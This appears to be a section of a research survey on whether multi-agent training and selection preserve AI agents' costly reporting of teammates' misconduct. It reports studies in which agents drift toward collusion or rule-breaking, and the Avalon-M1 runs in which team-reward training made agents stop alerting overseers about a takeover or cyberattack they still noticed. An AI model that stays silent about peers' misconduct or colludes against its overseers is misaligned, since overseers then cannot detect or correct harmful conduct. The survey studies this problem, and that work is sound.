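At least one costly disposition has evolved in simulation. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind used population-based training to evolve a motive that led simulated agents to give up points for the good of their group. This worked when all the agents in a game had the same motive, or when a program matched cooperative agents with one another. The agents gave up points by cleaning up waste or leaving fruit unpicked, so the experiment tested ordinary cooperation rather than reporting. Other simulations from 2018 to 2023 let agents penalise misbehaviour, which is closer to reporting, but those agents acquired the habit through learning, not selection.

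### Two games about apples

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. In both, five players move around a grid for 1,000 steps. Each player sees only the squares near it and earns one point for each apple it picks.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate body of water is clean enough. Waste builds up steadily, and each game begins with too much of it for any apples to grow. Cleaning earns no points, and a player that cleans is away from the field while the others pick. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby and never return to a patch that players have picked bare. A player that leaves the last few apples may lose them to the next player.

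The payoffs in Cleanup resemble those of costly reporting. Suppose a cleaner gives up 20 apples to make 60 more grow, which the five players share equally. The cleaner ends up 8 apples worse off, while the group as a whole gains 40. Harvest is more like refusing to cheat, since a cooperative player only has to limit its own harvesting.

Players in either game could also fine one another. A fine cost the player that imposed it 1 point and the target 50.

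### An inherited motive and a learned habit

Each agent had two parts. A policy network chose its actions, and a much smaller reward network gave it extra reward during training, depending on how well all five players had been doing. For player i, the extra reward was

u_i = vᵀσ(Wᵀf_i + b),

where f_i lists the five players' recent points, σ turns negative numbers into zero, and W, b and v are the numbers that evolve. There are only fourteen of them. In the more successful version, "recent points" meant a running total that shrank by 2.5% at each step, so an apple counted for half as much after about 27 steps.

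The reward network is the agent's inherited motive, and in the main experiment it evolved separately from the policy:

1. The program picked one reward network and five of the population's 50 policy networks at random, and gave all five players the same reward network.
2. The five played a game, and ordinary gradient updates trained each policy on its own points plus the extra reward.
3. The program credited each policy with its own player's points and the reward network with the total for all five players. Fines counted against these scores, and the extra reward did not count at all.
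4. After a trial period of four million steps, policies that scored well replaced weaker policies, and reward networks that scored well replaced weaker reward networks, with small random changes.

Policies therefore learned quickly, within and between games, while the motive changed slowly over many games. Copies of a policy also inherited what the original had learned, as in the Lamarckian evolution described earlier.

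### Which groups cooperated

Wang and colleagues compared this shared reward network with two simpler designs. In one, each agent had its own reward network, which the program copied according to that agent's points. In the other, agents had no reward network and learned only from their own points.

The experiments also varied which agents played together. Random matchmaking picked five agents regardless of their behaviour. Assortative matchmaking ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank, which should raise relatedness within groups. In Cleanup, the ranking depended on how long an agent had spent cleaning in its last game. In Harvest, it depended on how far an agent's points fell below the average for its game.

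| Reward network | Matchmaking | Group total in Cleanup | Group total in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by the group | Random | As high as with assortative matchmaking | As high as with assortative matchmaking |

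Ordinary population-based training produced no useful cooperation in either game. The total in Cleanup was 0, which means the agents picked no apples. The total in Harvest was 400, which is what a group gets if everyone picks as fast as possible.

Giving each agent its own reward network made little difference under random matchmaking. Wang and colleagues explain that such networks tend to evolve to be selfish. The rule for reporters predicts this. In random groups of five, relatedness (r) is about 0.2, so in the cleaning example rB is 12, less than the cost of 20. A network that made its owner clean would therefore leave fewer copies than one that kept its owner in the field.

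Assortative matchmaking did not help when agents had no reward network. This is more surprising, because grouping cleaners together should have protected them from free riders. It probably failed because each agent still learned from its own points, so cleaners learned to stop cleaning before selection could favour them. A developer who groups reporters together and copies the best teams could have the same problem if training between rounds of copying rewards only individual scores.

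Assortative matchmaking worked very well when agents also had inherited motives, but it needs a reliable measure of cooperation. The measure in Harvest was crude, because an agent may earn less than average either by leaving apples for others or by being bad at finding them. Ranking agents by their willingness to report would be harder still, because an agent that has never seen misconduct has nothing to report, and an agent can make false accusations to raise its rank.

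### Why the shared network worked

The shared network produced equally good results under random matchmaking, which requires no measure of cooperation. Its results even matched those of a set of preferences that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues had designed by hand for the same games in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018).

Sharing the reward network removed selection on the motive within groups. All five players had the same network, so no rival network in the game could benefit from a cleaner's work without sharing the loss. Relatedness was 1 for reward networks, although the policies were a random mix. The 20 apples a cleaner gave up counted against the network, but the 60 extra apples counted in its favour.

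Policies still competed as individuals, and one that stayed in the field while others cleaned could be copied more often. But each copy then learned from whichever reward network its next group received, which could train it to clean. In principle, policies might have evolved to learn more slowly and so resist this training, because the program copied their learning rates along with their weights. The high group totals suggest that this did little harm.

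Wang and colleagues also emphasise that picking an apple brings an immediate reward, whereas the damage from overpicking appears much later and affects everyone, so an individual learner has trouble connecting the two. Evolution can select reward networks by their results over whole games, favouring one that gives agents an immediate reward for acting well. A second version of the network, which used the points that players expected to earn in future, was less stable and usually did worse. It gave useful rewards only after the agents had learned to predict those points well.

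The evolved motives differed between the games. Wang and colleagues interpret the weights from Cleanup to mean that it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, agents seemed to need more complicated motives, perhaps because they also had to respond when others picked too much.

The disposition to clean was costly for the policy but not for the reward network. A policy that cleaned earned fewer points than a free rider and so was less likely to be copied, whereas the reward network's copying depended on the group's total points. Costly reporting might evolve in the same way, with training discouraging agents from staying silent and selection preserving the motive behind that training.

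This reward network received only the players' points, so it could not reward an agent specifically for exposing cheating. It could reward an agent for its teammates' points, but that would discourage the agent from reporting cheating that earned the team more points. To select for reporting, an experimenter would need to add information about misconduct and reports, then score groups so that true reports were worthwhile.

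The other obstacle is that selecting groups by their total points did not favour enforcement. In Harvest, groups with the better version of the shared network fined one another less than groups with individual networks did. A fine removed 51 points from the group's total, so it helped the group only if it saved more than 51 apples. A report that used three tool calls might reduce a team's total by much less than a fine did, but one that led the overseer to reject the whole job could reduce it by far more.

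### Population growth tied to success

*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, by Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019), also used ideas from evolution, but for a different purpose. Each agent belonged to a species whose members shared one policy network, and lived on an island that ran its own copy of a game. If a species scored well on one island, more of its members went there for later games. The name refers to Thomas Malthus's argument that rising incomes lead to population growth.

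One game tested whether crowding could help agents discover better strategies. Agents played young clams that could swim before settling permanently, and they earned more if they settled near distant patches of nutrients. Agents trained alone settled immediately, since every step spent swimming reduced their reward unless they found a patch. A standard method of making agents curious didn't reliably solve this. In growing populations, agents had to spread out because crowded clams earned nothing. This led them to the patches, and they kept settling near them even when tested alone. Agents trained in groups fixed at 32 also found the patches, but less consistently, and eventually went back to settling immediately.

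In another game, agents ate two kinds of shrub that hindered each other's growth. Specialists in one kind benefited when specialists in the other were nearby. Populations with four species earned more than populations with one, because a single network no longer had to learn both jobs and decide which to do.

Neither game tested altruism. Leibo and colleagues tested whether changing population sizes could help agents explore and form mutually beneficial partnerships. They call one version of the shrub game a social dilemma because specialists in one shrub earned much more than specialists in the other, but each kind of specialist did better when the other was present.

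The method also couldn't have shown whether a costly disposition would survive. Each species kept the same total number of members, so success changed where they lived, not how many there were. A species of reporters could have lost points in every game without dying out. The clam game does suggest that competition can make agents try behaviour they would never discover alone, and reporting has to arise somehow before selection can spread it. But the clams had their own reason to move apart, and a crowded team gives its members no similar reason to report.

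### Agents that learn to punish

Hughes and colleagues studied enforcement in Cleanup and Harvest, and three later papers examined it in other ways. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gave agents rules about which berries to avoid. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) let agents work out their group's rules by seeing whom it punished. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) combined punishment with reputation and a choice of partners.

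| Study | Who pays for a sanction | What repaid the enforcer | Learned or evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | The enforcer loses 1 point and the target 50 | Relief from a form of envy, set by hand | Learned |
| Köster and colleagues | The enforcer pays 20 points and the target loses 35 | A reward of 35 for hitting a rule-breaker | Learned |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | The enforcer uses up a move, and a target hit twice loses 10 points | A bonus for punishing what the group punishes | Learned |
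| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Both the enforcer and the target | Possibly a better reputation, and so better partners | Learned |

Hughes and colleagues built envy and guilt into their agents' rewards. Player i received

U_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)]Σmax(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)]Σmax(r_i − r_j, 0),

where r_i is its own recent points, the sums cover the other players j, and N is the number of players. The weight α determines how much a player dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. The best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. With five players, a teammate's lead of 10 points then reduces an envious agent's reward by 12.5. Fining the teammate costs 1 point and turns its lead into a deficit, so the agent has a strong reason to do it.

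In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to stop the others from overpicking. The other four could be second-order free riders without the apples running out, which supports the idea that a team may need only one reliable reporter. However, the group lost a huge number of points to fines. Hughes and colleagues also found that delaying the envy made the policing ineffective, because the fines no longer came soon after the overpicking.

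Envy didn't help in Cleanup. A player can learn from fines not to pick an apple, but fines don't make cleaning any more attractive. Guilt worked better, and in groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned. But most of the group had to feel guilty, because selfish players could easily exploit the guilty ones. Reporting probably has the same limitation as fines and is better suited to stopping hardcoded answers than to making a lazy teammate work.

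The agents in this study lost real points by fining others, so their enforcement was costly by the standard used for peer-reporting. But Hughes and colleagues chose a fixed strength for the agents' envy and left open whether it could evolve. A year later, Wang and colleagues partly answered that question by evolving motives that worked as well, although the groups that did best relied less on fines.

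In the study by Köster and colleagues, enforcement was profitable from the start. Eating a forbidden berry made an agent appear a different colour to the others. An agent that hit a marked rule-breaker earned a net 15 points, while one that hit an innocent agent lost 20. This reward resembles the bounty for verified reports discussed earlier, except that an always-correct mark replaced the overseer's check. Second-order free-riding was not a problem, since an agent that left the punishment to others missed out on the reward. The group still lost 20 points each time a rule-breaker was punished, because the enforcer's reward came from the target.

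### Practice, forgetting and false targets

One of the forbidden berries was poisonous. After a delay of 100 steps, it reduced the value of every later berry from 4 points to 1, and agents never learned to avoid it without the rule. With the rule, they first became good at punishing and only later stopped eating the berry, because breaking the rule went unpunished until others enforced it.

Köster and colleagues then forbade a harmless berry as well. This "silly rule" gave agents more chances to practise enforcement. They ate less of the poisonous berry and, unlike some groups without the extra rule, didn't relapse into punishing innocent agents. In the 2020 version of the study, the silly rule clearly raised the group's total only in the middle of training. In the published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster,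 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) claim more broadly that the extra taboo further improves overall returns.

If the same is true of reporting, agents may learn it more easily when they often see minor misconduct, and may struggle to learn it when serious misconduct is rare. The experiment is therefore relevant to how reporting might arise, but much less informative about whether costly reporting would persist, because agents were rewarded for enforcement throughout.

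Vinitsky and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their agents seemed to lose the ability to enforce a rule once it had worked. Each agent had a classifier, a small network trained on a public record of everyone's sanctions to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour. An agent received a bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicted the group would punish, and a penalty for punishing anything else.

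Groups with this design were better at agreeing on one type of berry to plant or one type of pollution to clean, and they earned more even with the penalties agents received subtracted. The improvement came from punishing different targets, and these agents did not punish less than ordinary learners. The improvement was smaller when agents learned only from sanctions they observed themselves.

Partway through training, the researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning. Otherwise, the group's total rose early and then fell quickly. They weren't certain why. The classifiers may have forgotten how to recognise bad behaviour after it disappeared, which allowed it to return. Or agents may have kept punishing good behaviour by accident, and the classifiers learned to approve of this. The first explanation resembles the drift that can occur among reporters when nobody cheats, except that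 here the loss would happen through learning rather than copying.

Groups also sometimes agreed on a bad rule. In the berry game, half of the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, but some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. An agent that learns what to punish from its group will enforce bad rules as readily as good ones.

Dasgupta and Musolesi criticise many earlier studies for letting agents punish only wrongdoers. Their own analysis includes unjust punishment because agents that compete for partners may punish cooperative rivals to make themselves look better. The false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations had a similar purpose.

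The paper also distinguishes direct punishment, in which an agent punishes its own partner, from third-party punishment, in which it punishes someone for how they treated another agent. An agent that reports a cheat on a separate part of the job is more like a third-party punisher, because it may not have been harmed itself. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation in the long run than direct punishment, and using both produced the most cooperation in the fewest games. But populations with direct punishment had significantly higher total rewards. If developers copied whole groups and chose those with the highest rewards, they could eliminate third-party punishment even though it produced more cooperation.

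### From sanctions to reports

In these simulations, an agent can fine or zap another without evidence or an overseer's agreement, so the simulations leave out much of the burden and uncertainty of reporting. They also used small networks that learned simple games from scratch, whereas a language model already has tendencies to report or stay silent before selection begins.

The most important difference is that the group's interests match the experimenter's in Cleanup and Harvest, but not in a coding team that fools its tests. In both games, more apples are good for the group and nobody outside it wants anything else, so a motive that raises the group's total is also good by the experimenter's standard. In the coding team, an agent like the ones Vinitsky and colleagues built would lose reward for objecting to a cheat that its teammates accepted.

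The agents in these studies penalised one another directly in small games, and none reported to an overseer whose interests could differ from the group's. Harvest could include such a conflict if the orchard had an owner who wanted some trees left untouched, and if players could spend time telling the owner who had picked from them. Selecting groups by the number of apples they picked would probably eliminate the players that reported, while selecting groups by the state of the protected trees might preserve those players.

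## What happens when language-model agents are copied by score?

Copying language-model agents by score has favoured selfish strategies in large groups and sometimes preserved cooperation in small ones. Most of the evidence comes from economic games in which an agent gives something up for its group. The agents have no overseer and no misconduct to report, so these games can only show how a self-sacrificing disposition fares when it comes from a language model instead of a small network trained from scratch.

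### Selfish and collective strategies

The largest of these experiments is in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. It has 512 simulated users, each with a model and an attitude that others can imitate. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Before the evolution began, the researchers asked each model for "collective" and "selfish" strategies, using four words for each attitude, such as "altruistic" for collective and "opportunistic" for selfish. The model described each strategy in plain language and then turned it into a short program, which produced 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game.

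The programs played three games of 20 rounds each. Players were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

- **Public goods:** each player keeps 1 point or contributes it. Contributions double in value, and all players share them equally.
- **Collective risk:** each player keeps 1 point or gives it up to help prevent a disaster. If at least half give it up, everyone receives 2 points.
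- **Common pool:** each player takes a small or large share of a stock that regrows. If everyone takes the large share in the first round, nothing is left to regrow.

In each generation, every user played at least four games in randomly formed groups. It then compared its score with that of one other user, picked at random from the whole population, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

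1/(1 + e^(−β(s_j − s_i))),

where s_i is its own score and s_j the other user's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The number β sets the strength of selection. If the other user scored 0.2 more, the chance of copying is 55% at β = 1 and 69% at β = 4. The researchers ran each setting 100 times for 2,000 generations. The table gives the average share of users with the collective attitude over the last 100 generations.

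| Group size and strength of selection | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4, β = 0.25 | 53% | 26% | 61% |
| Groups of 4, β = 1 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Groups of 4, β = 4 | 18% | 24% | 12% |
| Groups of 64, β = 0.25 | 23% | 24% | 36% |
| Groups of 64, β = 1 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Groups of 64, β = 4 | 4% | 3% | 6% |

Selfish strategies dominated the groups of 64 in every game, and everyone did poorly. On a scale where 0% is the lowest possible group total and 100% the highest, these groups reached 4%, 23% and 15% at β = 1, while groups of four reached 65%, 57% and 91%.

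In groups of four, the collective attitude remained common in the public-goods and common-pool games only while selection was fairly weak. If scores had no effect on copying, each attitude would average 50%, because random changes are equally likely to produce either. The collective attitude's 40% share in the public-goods game therefore means that selection worked against it, though not strongly enough to make it rare. It became rare under stronger selection, at β = 4.

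In the common-pool game at β = 4, the group total rose from 91% to 94% even though the share of collective strategies fell to 12%. Gemini's selfish strategies had spread to 87% of users, but in groups of four even these usually preserved the stock. Similarly, an experimenter who counted only prompts that encourage reporting could underestimate how much reporting occurs, since agents with other prompts might still report.

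### Why group size matters

In the public-goods game, a player that contributes 1 point gets 2/n back, where n is the group size. It therefore loses 0.5 points in a group of four, as much as the reporter in the earlier worked example, and 0.97 points in a group of 64.

Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all users have the collective attitude, one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of such users, whereas a random group of 64 almost never will. The researchers suggest that these all-collective groups kept the attitude common by outscoring the others.

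That explanation is probably incomplete. Relatedness in random groups is about 1/n, or 0.25 in groups of four, and the total benefit of a contribution is 2. The rule for reporters then gives rB = 0.5, which is less than the cost of 1, so players that always contributed would decline even in groups of four. The researchers also raised the number of games per generation from four to 16, so a lucky grouping was less likely to decide a user's score. But the collective share stayed at 40% in the public-goods game and fell only from 56% to 54% in the common-pool game.

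A likelier reason is that most of the strategies responded to what others did. In a group of four, each player sees three others, so one that stops contributing changes a third of what the others see and may lose their cooperation for the remaining rounds. In a group of 64, hardly anyone would notice. A player in a small group can therefore gain by contributing. A reporter would benefit from a report only if others knew about it and responded, as with the punishers that Krasnow and colleagues modelled.

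The collective-risk game most resembles a team in which everyone can leave reporting to the others, because contributions beyond the required half are wasted. Players with collective strategies often contributed when no more contributions were needed, so selfish players could keep their point and still receive the reward of 2. At β = 1, only 18% of users kept the collective attitude, even in groups of four. Prompting every agent to report every cheat could fail in the same way.

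### Reputation and punishment

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which groups of 12 agents played a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units and was paired at random with another agent in each of 12 rounds. One agent in each pair could give units to the other, which received twice the amount given. No pair met again, so recipients could not return the favour, but donors could see how recipients had treated others, which let them recognise free riders and give them less.

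After each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this repeated for ten generations. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average scores, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When Vallinder and Hughes also let agents spend resources to punish one another, Claude's scores rose further, but the other two models' scores did not. Over the generations, Claude's strategies became more elaborate and took into account how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved, while GPT-4o's agents became less trusting.

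Punishment here is a sanction, and donors could easily tell whom to punish because the program gave each of them its partner's record. A higher average score doesn't show whether the agents that punished did better than those that left punishment to others.

Selection happened only within a single group of 12. Results varied between runs of the same model, so a developer could also select between groups by copying the most successful ones. Claude wrote the new strategies itself, which makes it hard to know how much of its improvement came from selection. A neutral condition without selection, like the one in the simulated-market study, would help answer this.

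These models are now old. The study of 512 users tested newer models and found much less cooperation in large groups, but it didn't retest the result on punishment, because its players were anonymous and could not punish anyone.

### Imitating what paid off

Agents can also pick up a successful behaviour without anyone copying them by score, as when cheating spread through Vaid's networks. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Tipping Process* whether experience of what succeeds could override an agent's training.

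In one test, eight agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decided in each of three rounds whether to invest in a shared pool. If enough agents invested, everyone's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the investors lost 20% and the others lost nothing. After each round, the agents saw one another's choices and the result. Han and colleagues called investing "collusion" and had trained two versions of the model to avoid it.

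The training initially reduced investment, as intended. When success required four investors, 76.8% of agents on the original model invested at first, compared with 57.1% and 35.7% of agents on the two trained versions. But when two or four investors were enough, early successes led more agents to invest in later rounds. In one group running on a trained version, the number of investors rose from five to seven and then to all eight. When success required six or eight investors, early failures often drove investment almost to zero.

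This is weak evidence about the spread of rule-breaking, because the agents' instructions described an ordinary investment and contained no rule against it. The payoffs are more informative. In a successful round, an agent that kept its money gained the same 20% as the investors, so copying the top scorers within a group would not have favoured investors. The agents apparently adopted investing because it had worked for the group. For the same reason, they might adopt a cheat that raises the whole team's test score, and a teammate that reported it would be threatening a method that everyone had seen succeed.

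Han and colleagues measured a clearer decline in agents that worked alone on mathematics problems. An agent lost 0.7 points for running code and 0.2 for reasoning without it, which was usually enough for easy problems. One version of Qwen3-4B had received rewards in training for correct answers and for using code. Before it was given any easy problems, it used code on 57.3% of hard ones. After five rounds, it did so on 17.2%, and its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The original model's code use also fell, from 45.2% to 24.8%.

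No agent in this test broke a rule or copied a peer, so the test is closer to monitoring when cheating is rare. An agent that has read its teammates' code many times and found nothing wrong may conclude that checking wastes tool calls, and then miss a serious case of cheating.

In a third test, agents bargained in two opposing groups. They abandoned their assigned side more often when the groups were very unequal, such as one against seven, and agents in the minority were especially easy to sway. A lone reporter among nine silent agents might face similar pressure. However, training on examples of agents staying in their roles kept such lapses at a low level in all six rounds, so experience doesn't always override training.

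### Protecting a lineage against shared risk

Some copies of an agent might report even though the environment rewards silence in most generations. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a lineage whose copies choose between a task action, which completes the assigned work, and a conduct action, which follows a rule. In the paper's main example, the environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in the other 20%. All copies in a generation face the same conditions, and only those that choose the rewarded action leave descendants.

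If f is the share of copies that choose the task action and each successful copy leaves m descendants, the lineage grows by a factor of mf when the environment rewards the task and m(1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Its long-run growth rate is therefore

log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f),

which is highest when 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), or f = 0.8. The table shows the effect over five generations, four that reward the task and one that rewards conduct, if each successful copy leaves two descendants.

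| Copies that choose the task action | Average chance that a copy is rewarded | Size of the lineage after five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | Extinct |
| 90% | 74% | 2.1 times its original size |
| 80% | 68% | 2.6 times its original size |
| 50% | 50% | Unchanged |

Always choosing the task gives each copy its best chance of a reward, but the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct instead. If the copies split 80 to 20 between the task and conduct, the average copy's chance of a reward falls to 68%, but the lineage grows fastest.

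Brennan and colleagues don't discuss peer-reporting, but one can interpret it as the conduct action. Suppose a developer usually copies the agents that finish the most work, but in one generation out of five it audits everyone and copies only the agents that reported a cheat. Reporting then lowers an agent's chance of being copied from 80% to 20%. Yet a lineage that never reports survives for only about five generations on average, because the first audit ends it.

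This is insurance against a shared risk rather than altruism. Reporters survive an audit because the audit rewards them, and their reports need not help anyone else. In the rule for reporters, by contrast, reporting spreads because it benefits other agents that tend to report. The lineage also doesn't need variation in its weights, because randomness alone can make copies of one model act differently.

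The insurance helps only when the copies share the same risk. If the developer audited each copy separately with a 20% chance, some copies would pass in every generation, and the lineage would grow fastest by never reporting. If all copies faced the same conditions in only half of the generations, the best split would be 88 to 12. A developer who wants this mechanism to preserve reporters should therefore audit all teams in the same generation instead of spreading spot checks evenly over time.

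It also depends on harsh selection. Extending the calculation shows that if a copy that chose the wrong action left at least a quarter as many descendants as one that chose correctly, the lineage would do best by always choosing the task. Because standard population-based training replaces only the weakest agents at each step, many silent agents could survive an audit, and the lineage would have less need for reporters.

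Ordinary reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce the 80 to 20 split. When Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks to repeat whichever of their own actions had earned a reward, the networks moved towards always taking the action rewarded more often, which in the reporting example is silence.

### How later training erodes learned conduct

Brennan and colleagues also asked what happens when an agent learns to follow a rule and then trains in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only finishing the task. Their simplest learner counts how often the environment has rewarded each action in a given situation. If it starts with no preference, meets the situation h times when only conduct earns a reward and then n times in the sandbox, its chance of choosing the task action is

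(1 + n)/(2 + h + n).

| Times the environment rewarded conduct | Sandbox cases before a first violation is more likely than not | Sandbox cases before the learner violates half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 100 | 12 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 1,000 |

If staying silent about a cheat counts as a violation, an agent that had earned 100 rewards for reporting would probably commit at least one by its twelfth sandbox case, although it would still report most of the time. A developer who checked only the average reporting rate could miss these early lapses. They would also appear sooner in a large deployment, where many copies face the same situation at once.

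Forgetting makes the habit much easier to reverse. A learner that moves 10% of the way towards the latest outcome each time will violate the rule at least half the time after seven sandbox cases, however long it spent learning the rule.

Small neural networks behaved similarly when Brennan and colleagues trained them to predict which action the environment would reward. The networks first encountered each situation about 139 times in an environment that never rewarded breaking certain rules. Those that kept training on their full history broke the rules 12% of the time after about 21 sandbox cases per situation, while those that trained only on the newest case broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four. Brennan and colleagues propose the same test for a language model, so whether a large model's reporting habit would fade in this way is still unknown. They also cite a companion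 paper by Lo and Zhao, which finds that costly aligned behaviour disappears from a population unless selection keeps rewarding it.

### What each copy inherits

These studies pass behaviour on in different ways, which affects what they can reveal about reporting.

| Study | What passes on | How it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | A choice of model and an attitude in the prompt | Users tend to copy higher scorers |
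| Vallinder and Hughes | The text of successful strategies | New agents read the survivors' strategies |
| Han and colleagues | A memory of earlier choices and rewards | The program adds it to the agents' next prompt |
| Brennan and colleagues | The split between actions in the theory, and weights in the network tests | Successful copies reproduce in the theory, while each network keeps its own weights as it trains |

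Copying an attitude passes on a strategy only roughly. Users who copied one received a new strategy from the same pool, so an unusually good strategy could not spread by itself. The wording of the attitudes was also unreliable. In the common-pool game, the word "collective" produced strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those written for words such as "altruistic". The choice of model may matter more for reporting, given the large gap Ozer and colleagues found between the Claude models and the others. If users switched from Claude to a higher-scoring model that rarely reports, reporting could collapse without any change to a model's weights.

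Strategy text can specify exactly when to report and what evidence to send, but a new agent may leave this rule out when it writes its own version. Memory can change behaviour within a few rounds, but the change may disappear when the developer clears the history.

A habit stored in the weights would survive that, but none of these experiments copied a language model's trained weights according to its score. Training a team's shared weights on a collective reward doesn't test this either, because no copies compete.

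## Does a shared reward favour reporting or silence?

A shared reward counts teammates' gains towards a reporter's own reward, so it encourages reporting only if those teammates benefit. Exposing a cheat can lose a team more points than it saves. Every member then has a reason to keep quiet, including an agent that would have lost nothing by reporting under an individual reward.

### When a report helps the team

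Suppose an agent on a coding team hardcodes an answer. The cheat passes the tests and earns the team g points, but it also breaks other parts of the product, which costs the team d points. With probability q, an overseer audits the job, finds the cheat and fines the team F points. If nobody reports, the team's expected gain from the cheat is

g − d − qF.

If a teammate reports the cheat straight away, the overseer cancels it before it can earn or break anything. The team then loses only L, the penalty for a reported case, which might come from the overseer rejecting honest work on the same job. The benefit of the report to the group is the difference between the two results:

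B = d + qF − L − g.

The table shows what happens when g is 3, d is 1 and F is 10.

| Chance of an audit (q) | Loss from a reported case (L) | Result if silent | Result if reported | Benefit of reporting (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | +1 | −5 | −6 |
| 0.3 | 5 | −1 | −5 | −4 |

Reporting is better for the team when the share of cheats that audits catch is above (g + L − d)/F. This threshold is one in five if the team loses nothing from a reported case (L = 0), and seven in ten if L is 5. An overseer who audits three jobs in ten and throws out the whole job whenever an agent reports a problem gives teams a good reason to stay silent.

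The reporter also bears a loss of its own, c, so reporting is favoured only if rB > c, where r is relatedness and B is the benefit to others. If c is 0.5 and B is 1, r has to exceed 0.5. A fully collective reward meets that condition, but random teams of ten don't.

The formula leaves out harm to anyone outside the team. The user might lose 100 points because of a cheat, but B stays the same unless that loss leads to more audits or larger fines. Late reports are also worth less. If the product has already broken, a report no longer saves d, and in the second row of the table B falls from 1 to 0. Late audits also lower B, because a fine can't influence which teams the developer copies if it arrives after the copying. If half of the audits in that row come too late, q is effectively 0.15 and B is −0.5.

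Even a positive B may not favour reporting when copying depends on rank. Suppose a cheat occurs in every team, half of the teams report it, and q is 0.3 with no loss for a reported case. The reporting teams all score 0. Among the silent teams, 70% escape an audit and score +2, and the other 30% score −8. If the developer replaces the bottom 20% of teams with copies of the top 20%, as in standard population-based training, every copied team is a silent one that escaped. Silent teams do worse on average, but their share rises from 50% to 55% in one round and keeps rising to about two thirds.

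### Training a team on one reward

No experiment has varied g, d, q, F and L to see whether reporting follows B. *Avalon-M1* comes closest. It trained a language model in teams on a single collective reward and measured reporting during training. The model has 120 billion parameters, with 12 billion active at a time, and was trained for 200 steps on 147 kinds of task, including software projects, scientific problems and betting simulations.

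For each task, the program made 16 attempts with the same policy. It then reinforced what the agents wrote in the attempts that scored above average and discouraged what they wrote in the others. An agent gained nothing by contacting an outsider, and the team's messaging tools reached only its own members. *Avalon-M1* lists extra penalties for faulty tool calls and for hiring too few agents, but none for hiding misconduct.

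The researchers tested ten saved versions of the model, from step 50 to step 200, in three scenarios. They ran each version 30 times in each scenario.

- **Takeover:** eight agents could revoke a human committee's control. They could also raise concerns with an independent inspector-general.
- **Safety report:** engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. They could also tell the regulator.
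- **Cyberattack:** other agents pressed the team to join an attack on a simulated model-hosting service. Team members could alert the evaluations team. The researchers based this scenario on the Hugging Face incident.

| Scenario | What the figures count | Step 50 | Middle of training | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Runs with a report to the inspector-general | 100% | At most 7% from step 100 | At most 7% |
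| Cyberattack | Runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 20% at step 100, then 0% to 3% from step 150 | 0% |
| Safety report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36% to 38% at steps 165 to 170 | 53% |

Refusal hardly changed. No agent took control from the committee or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every stage. The agents also still noticed the problem. Up to step 180, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97% to 100% of the cyberattack runs, even when almost none of them did so. That share fell to 90% and then 70% in the last versions.

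The cyberattack scenario is the most relevant to peer-reporting because the agents' peers were urging them to do something wrong. In the takeover scenario, nobody took control, so there was less misconduct to report and a fall in concerns is more excusable. The engineers had to decide what to do about a false document and a dangerous product, which is closer to ordinary whistleblowing. Their reporting recovered to 68% at step 190 before falling to 53%, and the difference between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant. A shared reward therefore didn't permanently reduce every kind of reporting.

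### More criticism inside the team

While reports to outsiders declined, agents checked one another's work more. The share of teams with at least one peer review (a message that judged a teammate's work and gave a verdict) rose from 40% to 67%. Jobs with titles such as verifier or critic rose from 13% to 26% of the jobs the chief executive filled.

Some of these reviews were blunt. On one mathematics problem, a critic found a colouring of five numbers that disproved a teammate's lemma, and the team then submitted another member's proof, which earned full marks. In a betting task, an analyst independently tested a colleague's model and found that it lost money, and the chief executive then stopped the trading.

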